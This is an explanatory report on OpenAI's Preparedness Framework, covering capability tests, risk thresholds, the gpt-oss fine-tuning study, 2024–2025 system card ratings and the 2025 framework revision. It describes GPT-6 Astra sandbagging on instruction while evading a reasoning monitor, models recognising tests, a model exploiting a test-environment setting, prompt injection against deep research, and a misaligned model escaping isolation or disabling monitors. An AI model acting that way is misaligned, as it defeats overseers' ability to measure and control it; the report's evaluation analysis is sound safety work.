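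Whether a model exceeds human performance can depend on which human score is used. On the test of practical laboratory knowledge, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63 percent, but the experts' most common answer to each question, taken together, scored 80 percent. Every model that OpenAI compared in August 2025 beat the first score, but none beat the second. In 2026, OpenAI's threshold for this test was 80 percent. For the Critical level in biology, where a suitable human score is harder to find, OpenAI set several thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It described setting these thresholds as difficult.

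Most of these tests are also proxies. OpenAI measures how well a model does tasks that it thinks would hold back a novice trying to make a weapon, such as working out why an experiment failed. It does not have the model guide a real novice through making one.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. Under the 2025 framework, the group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, or outside evaluators. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's security experts supervised the model as it looked for flaws in real software but gave it no advice, so that any success would be the model's own.

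A model that crosses an indicative threshold is not automatically rated High, because the group also considers how sound the tests were. This is sensible, since a benchmark may be faulty or too easy, but it also lets a company explain away an unwelcome score. Low scores may get less scrutiny, because the group can clear a model without a deep dive if no automated test reaches its threshold. A mistakenly low score may therefore go unnoticed.

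### Open weights and the gpt-oss study

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the pre-mitigation rating is close to a rating of the release itself. Users can get around nearly all of the model's safeguards, and OpenAI noted that it could not add new ones later or take the model back. The only remaining obstacles to misuse are any gaps that filtering the training data left in the model's knowledge, and the cost and difficulty of retraining it. Bowen and colleagues conclude that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities is clearly unsafe, however reliably it refuses harmful requests. A model without such capabilities may be safe to publish even if it refuses unreliably.

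For open weights, even a helpful-only test may understate the risk, because attackers can teach the model new skills as well as remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they trained one version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for biology and another for cybersecurity.

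The researchers trained the biology version to stop refusing, to use a web browser, and to answer specialist questions. In some exercises, it had to find errors that another OpenAI model had planted in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system or decodes data to recover a hidden piece of text. The researchers blocked websites containing the solutions.

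They compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3. They did not fine-tune the other developers' models.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite its training. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it was roughly level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

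The same effort achieved little in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits and abandoning promising approaches. A standard correction for refusals would therefore have been badly wrong in one of the two areas.

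The Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither fine-tuned version reached High, and OpenAI published the weights. The biology rating required some judgement because the model had beaten the experts on one test. To support it, OpenAI cited the model's weakness at correcting complicated procedures and its inability to process images, which limits its use in a laboratory. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

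The study is good evidence because few real attackers could train a model as well as its own developer can. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it also has gaps. The training data were limited and contained no real zero-day exploits, the scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not try to teach gpt-oss the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered from its original training data. They did compare gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. This suggests that the reduction had cost gpt-oss little ability and that an attacker would gain little by reversing it, although nobody tested that directly.

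The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could already do. It compared gpt-oss with versions of those models that had not been fine-tuned, which understated their abilities, so the true difference was probably smaller than it appeared. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High or Critical without any of them looking like a significant step.

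### Ruling an ability in or out

A fair test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers' methods may have failed to bring it out. OpenAI therefore regards a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in the real world. Someone may later find a better prompt or scaffold, or try more often.

The number of attempts alone can matter a great deal. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each of its simulated network attacks. A model that succeeded once in every 100 independent attempts would fail all 30 about 74 percent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times), and the testers would record a zero. An attacker with a copy of the weights could make hundreds of attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts on hacking challenges with this formula:

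percentage of challenges solved within k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. When α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each extra attempt helps less. For gpt-oss, they estimated that solving 75 percent of the professional-level set would take 367 attempts per challenge. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

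Proxy tests are better at ruling abilities out than at proving them. A model that can explain a failed experiment may still be unable to guide a novice through making a pathogen. But if guiding the novice depends on explaining failed experiments, and the model can't do that even after strong elicitation, testers have good reason to conclude that it is below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues used this reasoning for their hacking tests. Once models pass a proxy test, it can no longer be used to rule the ability out. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag tests because models did too well on them, and was considering retiring two of its biology tests.

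Testers also need to know how a model achieved a high score before they can treat it as proof of an ability. On one of OpenAI's protein tests, some interim versions of GPT-6 Astra used the name of a setting in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect. Models may also remember published solutions from their training data.

Developers may spend weeks unable to prove that a model has an ability or to rule it out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI concluded that it had. The August statement required much less evidence, since it meant only that the tests had not shown that Astra was below Critical. A developer that waits for proof before strengthening security leaves a possibly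 dangerous model less protected in the meantime. Acting on the possibility may waste time and money, but it is the safer rule when the possible harm is very large.

### Models that recognise or underperform in tests

Evaluators who elicit a model's capabilities assume that it is trying to do well. A model that successfully "sandbagged", or strategically underperformed on a test, would receive too low a rating. In April 2025, OpenAI listed sandbagging as a subject for further research because it could invalidate the company's other tests.

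By 2026, evaluators had clear evidence that models often recognise tests. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not strong evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. These tests measured conduct, however, and a model that recognises a test of its abilities may still do its best. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, but the institute could not yet determine how much this affected the model's behaviour.

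OpenAI told Astra to underperform, to test whether it could. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from about 85 to 69 percent. A drop of that size would take the model in the invented example from 60 percent to 44, below its threshold. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning missed most cases, although the same monitor caught the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost every time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag covertly, but gives no evidence that it did so in its capability tests.

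The 2025 framework suggests that testers either look for an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance or replace the measured score with a cautious upper estimate. Using an upper estimate resembles counting refusals as successes, but it is harder to calculate because testers may not be able to tell a deliberate wrong answer from a mistake, whereas they can see a refusal. Evaluators also search models' reasoning for signs that the model has noticed it is being tested, and check whether those signs are as common in simulations as in real use. OpenAI suggests that if a model reasons about how it will be graded, testers can treat the result much like one from a test whose questions had leaked into the training data.

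None of these methods is dependable if a model can control what it reveals in its reasoning. This mostly affects ratings that place a model below a risk threshold, since a model that crosses the threshold while holding back is at least that capable.

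## The ratings OpenAI published from 2024 to March 2025

Between August 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI published seven system cards with ratings under its first framework. In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. None of the seven models scored above Medium in any category, with or without safeguards. The framework restricted release only for models still rated High or Critical after safeguards, and further development only for those still rated Critical, so none of the published ratings required OpenAI to withhold a model or stop developing it.

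### The seven cards

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came first and covered a model that handles text, images and speech. The next two cards covered o1-preview and o1, "reasoning" models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Later cards covered Operator, which uses a web browser for its user, and o3-mini, a smaller, faster reasoning model. They also covered deep research, which searches the web and writes reports and runs on an early version of a larger model called o3, and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest language model at the time.

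| Model | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Low (biological threats only) | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1-preview | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Operator | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

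OpenAI rated every model Medium for persuasion, though GPT-4o barely reached that level. GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of the twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice Low. In a study of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips changed opinions 78 percent as much as human ones did, and the effect had nearly disappeared a week later.

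o1-preview was the first model to reach Medium in CBRN. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI had found that the o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the added risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, and because novices would still lack the laboratory skills.

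o3-mini was the first to reach Medium in autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering, and deep research was the first to reach it in cybersecurity. The levels did not rise with every release. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) put that model back at Low in both categories, and OpenAI noted that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the relevant tests.

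OpenAI built Operator on GPT-4o, and the *Operator System Card* reused GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity without new tests. For the other two categories, OpenAI adapted one test each to a model that can use a mouse and keyboard. Reusing ratings saves work when a new product adds only one ability, but it also carries over any mistakes in the original ratings.

### Which version the ratings describe

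OpenAI had planned a scorecard with separate columns for risk before and after safeguards. The scorecards it displayed with these cards instead had one level for each category, with no label showing which of the two it was. The text of the cards is usually clearer, but the meaning of the level changed between cards.

| Model | Rating in the card | Version tested | Release | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
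| GPT-4o | Pre-mitigation | Versions from training up to launch, plus a no-refusal version for biology | May 2024 (text) | 8 August 2024 |
| o1-preview | One unlabelled level on the scorecard | With and without safety training | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| o1 | Both, identical | A research model without safety training, and a near-final version with it | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
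| Operator | One unlabelled level | Operator for CBRN and autonomy, GPT-4o for the rest | 23 January 2025 | 23 January 2025 |
| o3-mini | Both, identical | A no-refusal research model and the released model, with a near-final version for some persuasion tests | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| Deep research | Post-mitigation | With and without safety training, with and without web access | Early February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
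| GPT-4.5 | Post-mitigation | With and without safety training | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 |

The missing labels could mislead readers. According to the GPT-4o card, the Safety Advisory Group classified the model "before mitigations". But on its web page for the card, OpenAI put the scorecard beside a reminder that it could deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of Medium or below, so a reader would naturally take the Medium rating for persuasion as a post-mitigation score.

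OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) and *o3-mini System Card* (2025) give both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation ratings. The Safety Advisory Group set the post-mitigation levels equal to the pre-mitigation ones "to err on the side of caution". This is a reasonable way to allow for jailbreaks, but it means the post-mitigation ratings cannot be used to check whether safeguards worked, which was OpenAI's purpose in introducing them.

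If the group had done the same with the first model rated High before mitigation, the model would also have been rated High after mitigation, and OpenAI could not have released it. To release the model, OpenAI would have had to lower a rating because of its safeguards for the first time, when its release schedule depended on the result, and without having shown in an easier case how it would make that judgment.

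OpenAI counted safeguards toward a rating only once, for part of the CBRN category. The near-final o1 refused every radiological and nuclear prompt that had produced a Medium or High rating in the version without safeguards, so OpenAI rated it Low for help with those weapons. The overall CBRN rating stayed at Medium because of biology. OpenAI did not explain why refusals were enough to lower one rating and not the other.

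For deep research and GPT-4.5, OpenAI described the levels as post-mitigation and gave no separate pre-mitigation level. A model rated Medium after mitigation could in principle be High without its safeguards. That is unlikely here, because OpenAI also tested versions without safeguards and reported none that reached High.

The conditions of release also affected at least one rating. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains the model's Medium rating for persuasion partly by its slowness, high running costs and tight usage limits, which made it unsuitable for mass campaigns. Someone who stole the model would still face the running costs but not the usage limits, so the limits do not belong in a pre-mitigation rating.

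### Cards that came after release

Two of the seven cards appeared after people had begun using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o's text features in May 2024 and published the card almost three months later. METR and Apollo Research also did their assessments after the text release. However, only a limited group of users had the new voice mode when the card appeared.

A LessWrong post, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, welcomed the outside tests but argued that they should have come before deployment. Its author had previously complained that OpenAI was not publishing its scorecards, and noted reports that the company had rushed the tests. The post also objected that OpenAI did not appear to have fine-tuned the model for the tests. OpenAI mentioned "custom training where relevant" and described a specially trained version for biology, but did not say whether it had fine-tuned the model for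 cybersecurity or autonomy.

OpenAI released deep research to Pro subscribers about three weeks before publishing its system card. It wrote that it had finished its safety tests and internal reviews before that launch, and that it used the time before a wider release for more testing. But until the card came out, outsiders had to take the rating on trust while customers were already using the model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) pointed out that OpenAI had at first said only that the model was rated Medium and promised a card later. That summary was already out of date when it appeared in July, because the card had come out in February.

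Some products had no system card of their own. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had largely tested an earlier version of o1, and that o1 pro, a stronger version that uses more computing power, raised the same problem.

### The o1 tests

OpenAI tested o1 in more ways than most of the other models, and the system card shows that assigning a Medium rating took a lot of judgement. The pre-mitigation version of o1 was a research model without the safety training that OpenAI gives its products.

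For biology, OpenAI had 46 specialists with doctorates compare the model's answers to long questions about creating biological threats with answers that human experts had written with internet access. Across thousands of comparisons, the specialists preferred the answers from the version without safeguards to the experts' answers 75 percent of the time for accuracy, 69 percent for clarity and 80 percent for how easy the procedure would be to carry out. OpenAI did not report overall figures for the version with safeguards because that version consistently refused some of the questions.

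These scores look high for a Medium rating, but o1 did less well in other tests. It did worse than the median scientist on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tried to design new chemical and biological weapons with the model's help. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios Medium and the other 12 Low. The model summarised published research well but added little to existing resources when they looked for designs that were both new and workable.

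In the nuclear tests, nine experts held 42 conversations with the version without safeguards and rated each on the framework's four levels. They initially rated four conversations High, but OpenAI sent those to other experts, who lowered all four ratings. For o3-mini, OpenAI also reported that later reviews lowered all eight High ratings among 123 conversations.

The reviewers may have been right all 12 times, since one person's opinion of one conversation is a weak basis for a rating. But for o1, OpenAI sent only conversations rated High or above for further review, so the process could correct ratings that were too high but would miss any that were too low. OpenAI also used no classified information, which limited its ability to test some steps in making a nuclear weapon.

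The cybersecurity results raise doubts about elicitation. OpenAI gave the models 12 attempts at each hacking challenge.

| Difficulty | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 50% | 46% |
| College | 25% | 13% |
| Professional | 16% | 13% |

o1 was supposed to be the better model, yet it scored lower at every level. It also did worse on a set of machine-learning competitions. With ten attempts, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37 percent of them, compared with 27 percent for o1 without safeguards and 24 percent with them. OpenAI attributed most of the gap in the hacking tests to o1-preview's being better at following instructions.

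Mowshowitz thought the scores were too poor to take seriously as measurements of what o1 could do. METR's tests of an earlier version of o1 partly support him. METR judged that about 70 percent of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused the tools it had been given, and the model's score rose considerably after METR adapted the software around it. The scores therefore quite likely understate o1's abilities. In cybersecurity, though, a modest underestimate would have changed little, because moving from Low to Medium had no consequences under the framework and o1 would have had to be far better than its scores to reach High.

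It is also unclear how free of safeguards the pre-mitigation version was. OpenAI ran its standard refusal test, which covers topics such as violent crime, hate speech and self-harm, on versions with and without safety training. On requests for exploitative sexual content, the earlier o1-preview avoided unsafe answers 57 percent of the time without that training and 97 percent with it. o1 scored 96 percent without safety training and 100 percent with it, and the version without it scored at least 96 percent in every category.

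These numbers do not prove that the model was still refusing, because a model can avoid an unsafe answer without refusing, and this one clearly answered many of the biology questions. But a version that behaves safely at least 96 times in 100 is an odd baseline for the worst case. Eight weeks later, OpenAI described the baseline differently, saying it had actively trained the pre-mitigation version of o3-mini to be helpful and "not refuse even if the request would lead to unsafe answers".

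### Scores before and after safeguards

The later cards give several pairs of scores from the same test.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on producing a biological agent in quantity | GPT-4.5 | 59% | 0% |
| Questions on acquiring one | GPT-4.5 | 28% | 0% |
| Virology problems with images | Deep research, with web access | 62% | 55% |
| Fixing faulty laboratory procedures | o3-mini | 18% | 23% |
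| Fixing faulty laboratory procedures | GPT-4.5 | 18% | 18% |
| Practical computing tasks related to autonomy | GPT-4.5 | 25% | 40% |

The gap between scores with and without safeguards is by far the largest on the biological-threat questions. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.5 scored zero with safeguards because it refused to answer. On faulty laboratory procedures, where the questions look like ordinary science, it scored the same with and without safeguards. Safety training had changed which questions the model would answer but left its laboratory knowledge intact. Someone could still use that knowledge by getting past the refusals or by asking only innocent-looking questions.

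The zero shows only that GPT-4.5 refused when asked directly. OpenAI did not report a score for the same questions asked with jailbreaks.

On autonomy, by contrast, GPT-4.5 did better with safeguards than without them on the practical computing tasks, and slightly better on a test of fixing real software (38 percent against 35). The research version was probably weaker than the product, since safeguards are unlikely to have made the model more skilful. The same was later true of GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only version on one test. In one chart for o1, OpenAI plotted whichever version had passed more often.

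Some safeguards protect the user from outsiders. Deep research reads web pages, and an attacker can hide instructions in one, a technique called prompt injection. OpenAI tested whether such a page could make the model output the word "hacked". In text-only tests, this worked in 4.04 percent of 198 attempts without safeguards and in none of 197 with them. Tests with images gave higher rates. In one, an attacker could insert a random location into the answer 18.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 2.6 percent with them. The training helped, but these results have little to do with the framework's ratings, because being easy to trick doesn't make a stolen model more useful to a thief.

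### No published rating reached High

Deep research came closest to High. In its card, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, the threshold for High. It expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". Biosecurity experts tried to design new threats using the version without safeguards. They found it clearly better than o1, but none of the 31 scenarios reached High. A separate group judged that the model would not fully enable the average novice.

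The model was further from High in cybersecurity. With web access and 12 attempts, it solved 70 percent of the professional hacking challenges, but some of its success came from finding published solutions. On single attempts, removing those cases cut its score from 29.6 to 17.7 percent, roughly what it achieved without the web. OpenAI cautiously compared the inflated figure with its threshold for High and found even that too low.

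Every published rating was Medium or below, so neither the release gate nor the development gate blocked a model. OpenAI complied with both rules, but any company with such models would have done so. The cards record no delayed launch, pause in training, or disagreement between the advisory group and the leadership over a High rating, so they cannot show whether OpenAI would have followed the rules if a rating had required it to stop a release or further development.

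A High rating was also unlikely to appear in a system card, because OpenAI published the cards for models it had released. It might well not have published one for a model it rated High and kept inside the company. The advisory group gave o1 and o3-mini each the same rating before and after mitigation, and a High model treated the same way would have been ineligible for release.

The security gate is harder to assess because OpenAI only had to forecast a High rating to trigger it. OpenAI had promised to harden its security by the time any model reached High, and in February 2025 it publicly predicted that one soon would. The deep research card lists "further investment in enhanced security" among the company's measures but gives no details, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was on course to meet the deadline.

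### The argument for reporting both

In March 2025, just after the last of these cards, Bowen and three colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI published the paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They argued that companies should report tests both with and without safeguards, because the right decision depends on the two results together.

| | Released version refuses dangerous requests | Released version often complies |
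|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Probably safe to offer as a service or publish as weights | May be safe, but needs better safeguards before a more capable model |
| Dangerous abilities found | May be safe as a restricted service, with well-protected weights | Unsafe to deploy in any form until safeguards improve |

In their survey, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported both, and they praised the o1 card as the most thorough example. Anthropic reported on versions of Claude that seldom refuse, without defining how seldom, and Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. Meta published one sentence about its CBRN tests on Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. It said it had not detected a meaningful benefit to malicious actors, but did not say which version it had tested. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although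 the models still refused some requests. Alibaba reported a brief test of refusals for Qwen-2, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for DeepSeek-V3.

Independent testers could not fill the gap. They mostly tested the versions that customers use, probably because companies did not give them access to others.

Bowen and colleagues tested four released models on chemistry to show how the table might work in practice. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. These questions are harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. The researchers then used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, and had another automated grader judge whether the models complied.

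| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge, but GPT-4o was several times as likely to comply. If 60 percent accuracy counts as dangerous, o1 might still be safe to offer as a service, while GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first. If the limit is 80 percent, all four models could be acceptable, and GPT-4o's compliance would be a warning about its successors. The researchers chose these limits only as examples.

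The difference in compliance is probably real, since the margin of error on GPT-4o's score, about 16 percentage points with 39 questions, is too small to explain it. The measure of ability is weaker. The two models tied on the multiple-choice questions, but after much broader tests OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats and o1 Medium for CBRN. The comparison is imperfect, because one test concerned chemistry and OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o concerned biology. But a quiz on background knowledge probably cannot show whether a model could help someone carry out a difficult plan. Based on OpenAI's rating, GPT-4o belongs in the top right of the first table, with weak refusals and no dangerous ability.

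Another experiment supports testing without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues retrained open-weight Llama 3 models to be helpful-only, and the models refused much less but kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions.

### The case against full disclosure

A company might reasonably object that it needs only one good argument for safety, and that running both sets of tests takes time and money. If a model cannot do anything dangerous, its refusals hardly matter, and if nobody can get past its safeguards, its hidden abilities matter less. Bowen and colleagues replied that tests should also inform plans for the next model. Weak refusals on a harmless model are an early warning, and a company with strong safeguards still has to plan for their failure. This reply is more persuasive for leading developers, whose next model may well be dangerous, than for a small company far behind them.

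Testing can also create a risk, because a helpful-only version made for testing is an attractive target for thieves. Bowen and colleagues thought that good security and strict limits on access could deal with this. The extra risk is small if a thief could easily remove the released model's refusals anyway.

Publishing the details is more hazardous. A list of the questions that a model answered well, with its answers, would be a partial guide to making a weapon. Scores for each stage of the process are less dangerous, but an attacker could still use them to decide which model to steal and what to use it for. Publishing a test can also ruin it. OpenAI found that its deep research model looked up published solutions to hacking challenges, so the company put more trust in its own unpublished question sets. A thorough test of a model's nuclear risk would need help from the US Department of Energy,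 and much of it would presumably have to remain secret.

These are good reasons to withhold questions and answers, but weaker reasons to withhold ratings. OpenAI published percentages for GPT-4.5 at each stage of creating a biological threat without publishing the questions. Bowen and colleagues wanted companies, at a minimum, to state publicly whether a model had crossed each threshold. Where publishing more detail would be dangerous, companies would give their full methods and results confidentially to a government body such as an AI safety institute, which would write a public summary. The government would also have access to the version of the model without safeguards, so it could check the company's results.

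Confidential reporting would depend on governments having enough skilled testers and keeping the information secure. The public would also have to trust a summary it could not check, though the summary would come from someone other than the developer. Bowen and colleagues wanted a legal requirement. California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed, did not explicitly require tests both with and without safeguards. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI did require developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, but the code was not yet final.

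## OpenAI's change from risk ratings to capability thresholds, April 2025

On 15 April 2025, just before releasing o3, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Under the new version, the company would decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and then, in a separate review, whether the safeguards were good enough. This process replaced separate risk scores for the model with and without safeguards.

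OpenAI said its models had been safe to deploy until then, even without safeguards, because they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. It expected this to change soon, so it would have to depend on safeguards. It was also releasing better models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up.

### Two reports in place of two scores

The new Capabilities Report corresponds to only part of the old scorecard, although *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the scorecard under another name. The scorecard also had a column for risk after safeguards, whereas the report covers only what the model can do, as measured on a version that almost never refuses. The report's judgement is still a pre-mitigation rating, even though OpenAI stopped using the term.

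A Safeguards Report replaces the post-mitigation column of the earlier scorecard. It lists the ways a planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each to safeguards and security controls, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

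In 2023, OpenAI planned to check safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. In April 2025, it called that approach "flawed". Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed, because safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly but may fail against a jailbreak. For example, GPT-4.5's scores of zero on biological-threat questions showed only that it refused direct requests. Under version 2 of the framework, testers attack the safeguards. They might measure how much effort it takes to get a harmful answer, how many accounts an attacker can open without detection, or how quickly OpenAI fixes a newly discovered jailbreak.

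OpenAI can argue that a model is safe from misuse because users cannot get dangerous help from it, because monitors would stop them before they did too much harm, or because the people with access are trustworthy. In 2023 it was unclear how restricting access could lower a score based on test results, and the third argument settles that question.

The change also fits OpenAI's view that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". The same biological knowledge can help a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, so removing it from a model would harm legitimate work. Identity checks could give the researcher access while denying it to the poisoner. The 2023 rules already allowed such checks in principle, but under them a lower test score was the sign of success.

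### New definitions of High and Critical

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. High now means a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical means it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

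| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices with a basic technical background enough extra help to create a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
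| AI self-improvement | The model's effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model can fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

In biology, OpenAI narrowed the High and Critical levels. A model that helps an expert design a weak new threat no longer counts as High for that reason, and one that lets anyone create a known threat is no longer automatically Critical. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a large total increase cannot go unnoticed because each model is only slightly better than the last. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the biological and chemical definitions had improved. But Stein-Perlman pointed out that the High definition does not specify whether the model must enable one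 novice in 10,000 or all of them.

In cybersecurity, a Critical model now has to break "many" hardened critical systems rather than "all software projects", a requirement Mowshowitz had criticised. Mowshowitz considered the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged, but the difference matters because, on a strict reading of the 2023 wording, a model that failed on one program would not have met that part of the definition. Stein-Perlman worried more about the High threshold, because a model could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated their work.

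OpenAI split the old autonomy category in three and continued to track only self-improvement. It made the other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, "Research Categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. This group also includes sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. A model able to survive and copy itself in the wild would have been rated Critical in 2023, so this change means that ability alone no longer triggers a halt. OpenAI said it did not yet understand the threat well enough to make it a tracked category. Mowshowitz replied that a new benchmark showed models were already close to replicating themselves, and that uncertainty about a danger was no reason to demote it.

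Mowshowitz also thought the Critical threshold for self-improvement was much too high. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that pace, it would have built about three new generations of models before it recognised the danger. OpenAI describes this measure as a lagging indicator and a superhuman research agent as a leading one, so the delay matters only if testers fail to detect the agent.

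### What each threshold triggers

| Category | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High-standard security controls, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Cybersecurity | The same security controls and misuse safeguards, plus High-standard safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | The same halt |
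| AI self-improvement | High-standard security controls only | The same halt |

OpenAI singled out cybersecurity because a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, might use hacking skills to escape its isolated environment or disable the systems that monitor it. That would make every other risk harder for the company to control.

OpenAI can argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm because the model cannot act independently, has good values, reliably follows instructions, or lacks the access it would need, or because overseers would catch harmful actions. Stein-Perlman welcomed the attention to internal use but distrusted evidence based on how a model behaves in tests. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one task out of a million. It would pass a test of 10,000 tasks about 99 percent of the time, but a company that gave it ten million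 tasks should expect about ten catastrophes.

OpenAI does not define "large-scale" internal use. Stein-Perlman also found it unclear whether the requirement covers every model rated High for cybersecurity or only those that can also act independently for long periods. In the section on research categories, OpenAI lists a separate report on misalignment as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy if a model is rated High in any tracked category.

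A model that is High only in self-improvement faces far fewer requirements. The framework's main text requires safeguards before the release of any High model, but its table lists only security controls for this category. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI could sell access to such a model without further safeguards. OpenAI regarded High in this category as an early milestone, by which point it should have made significant progress in preparing for Critical.

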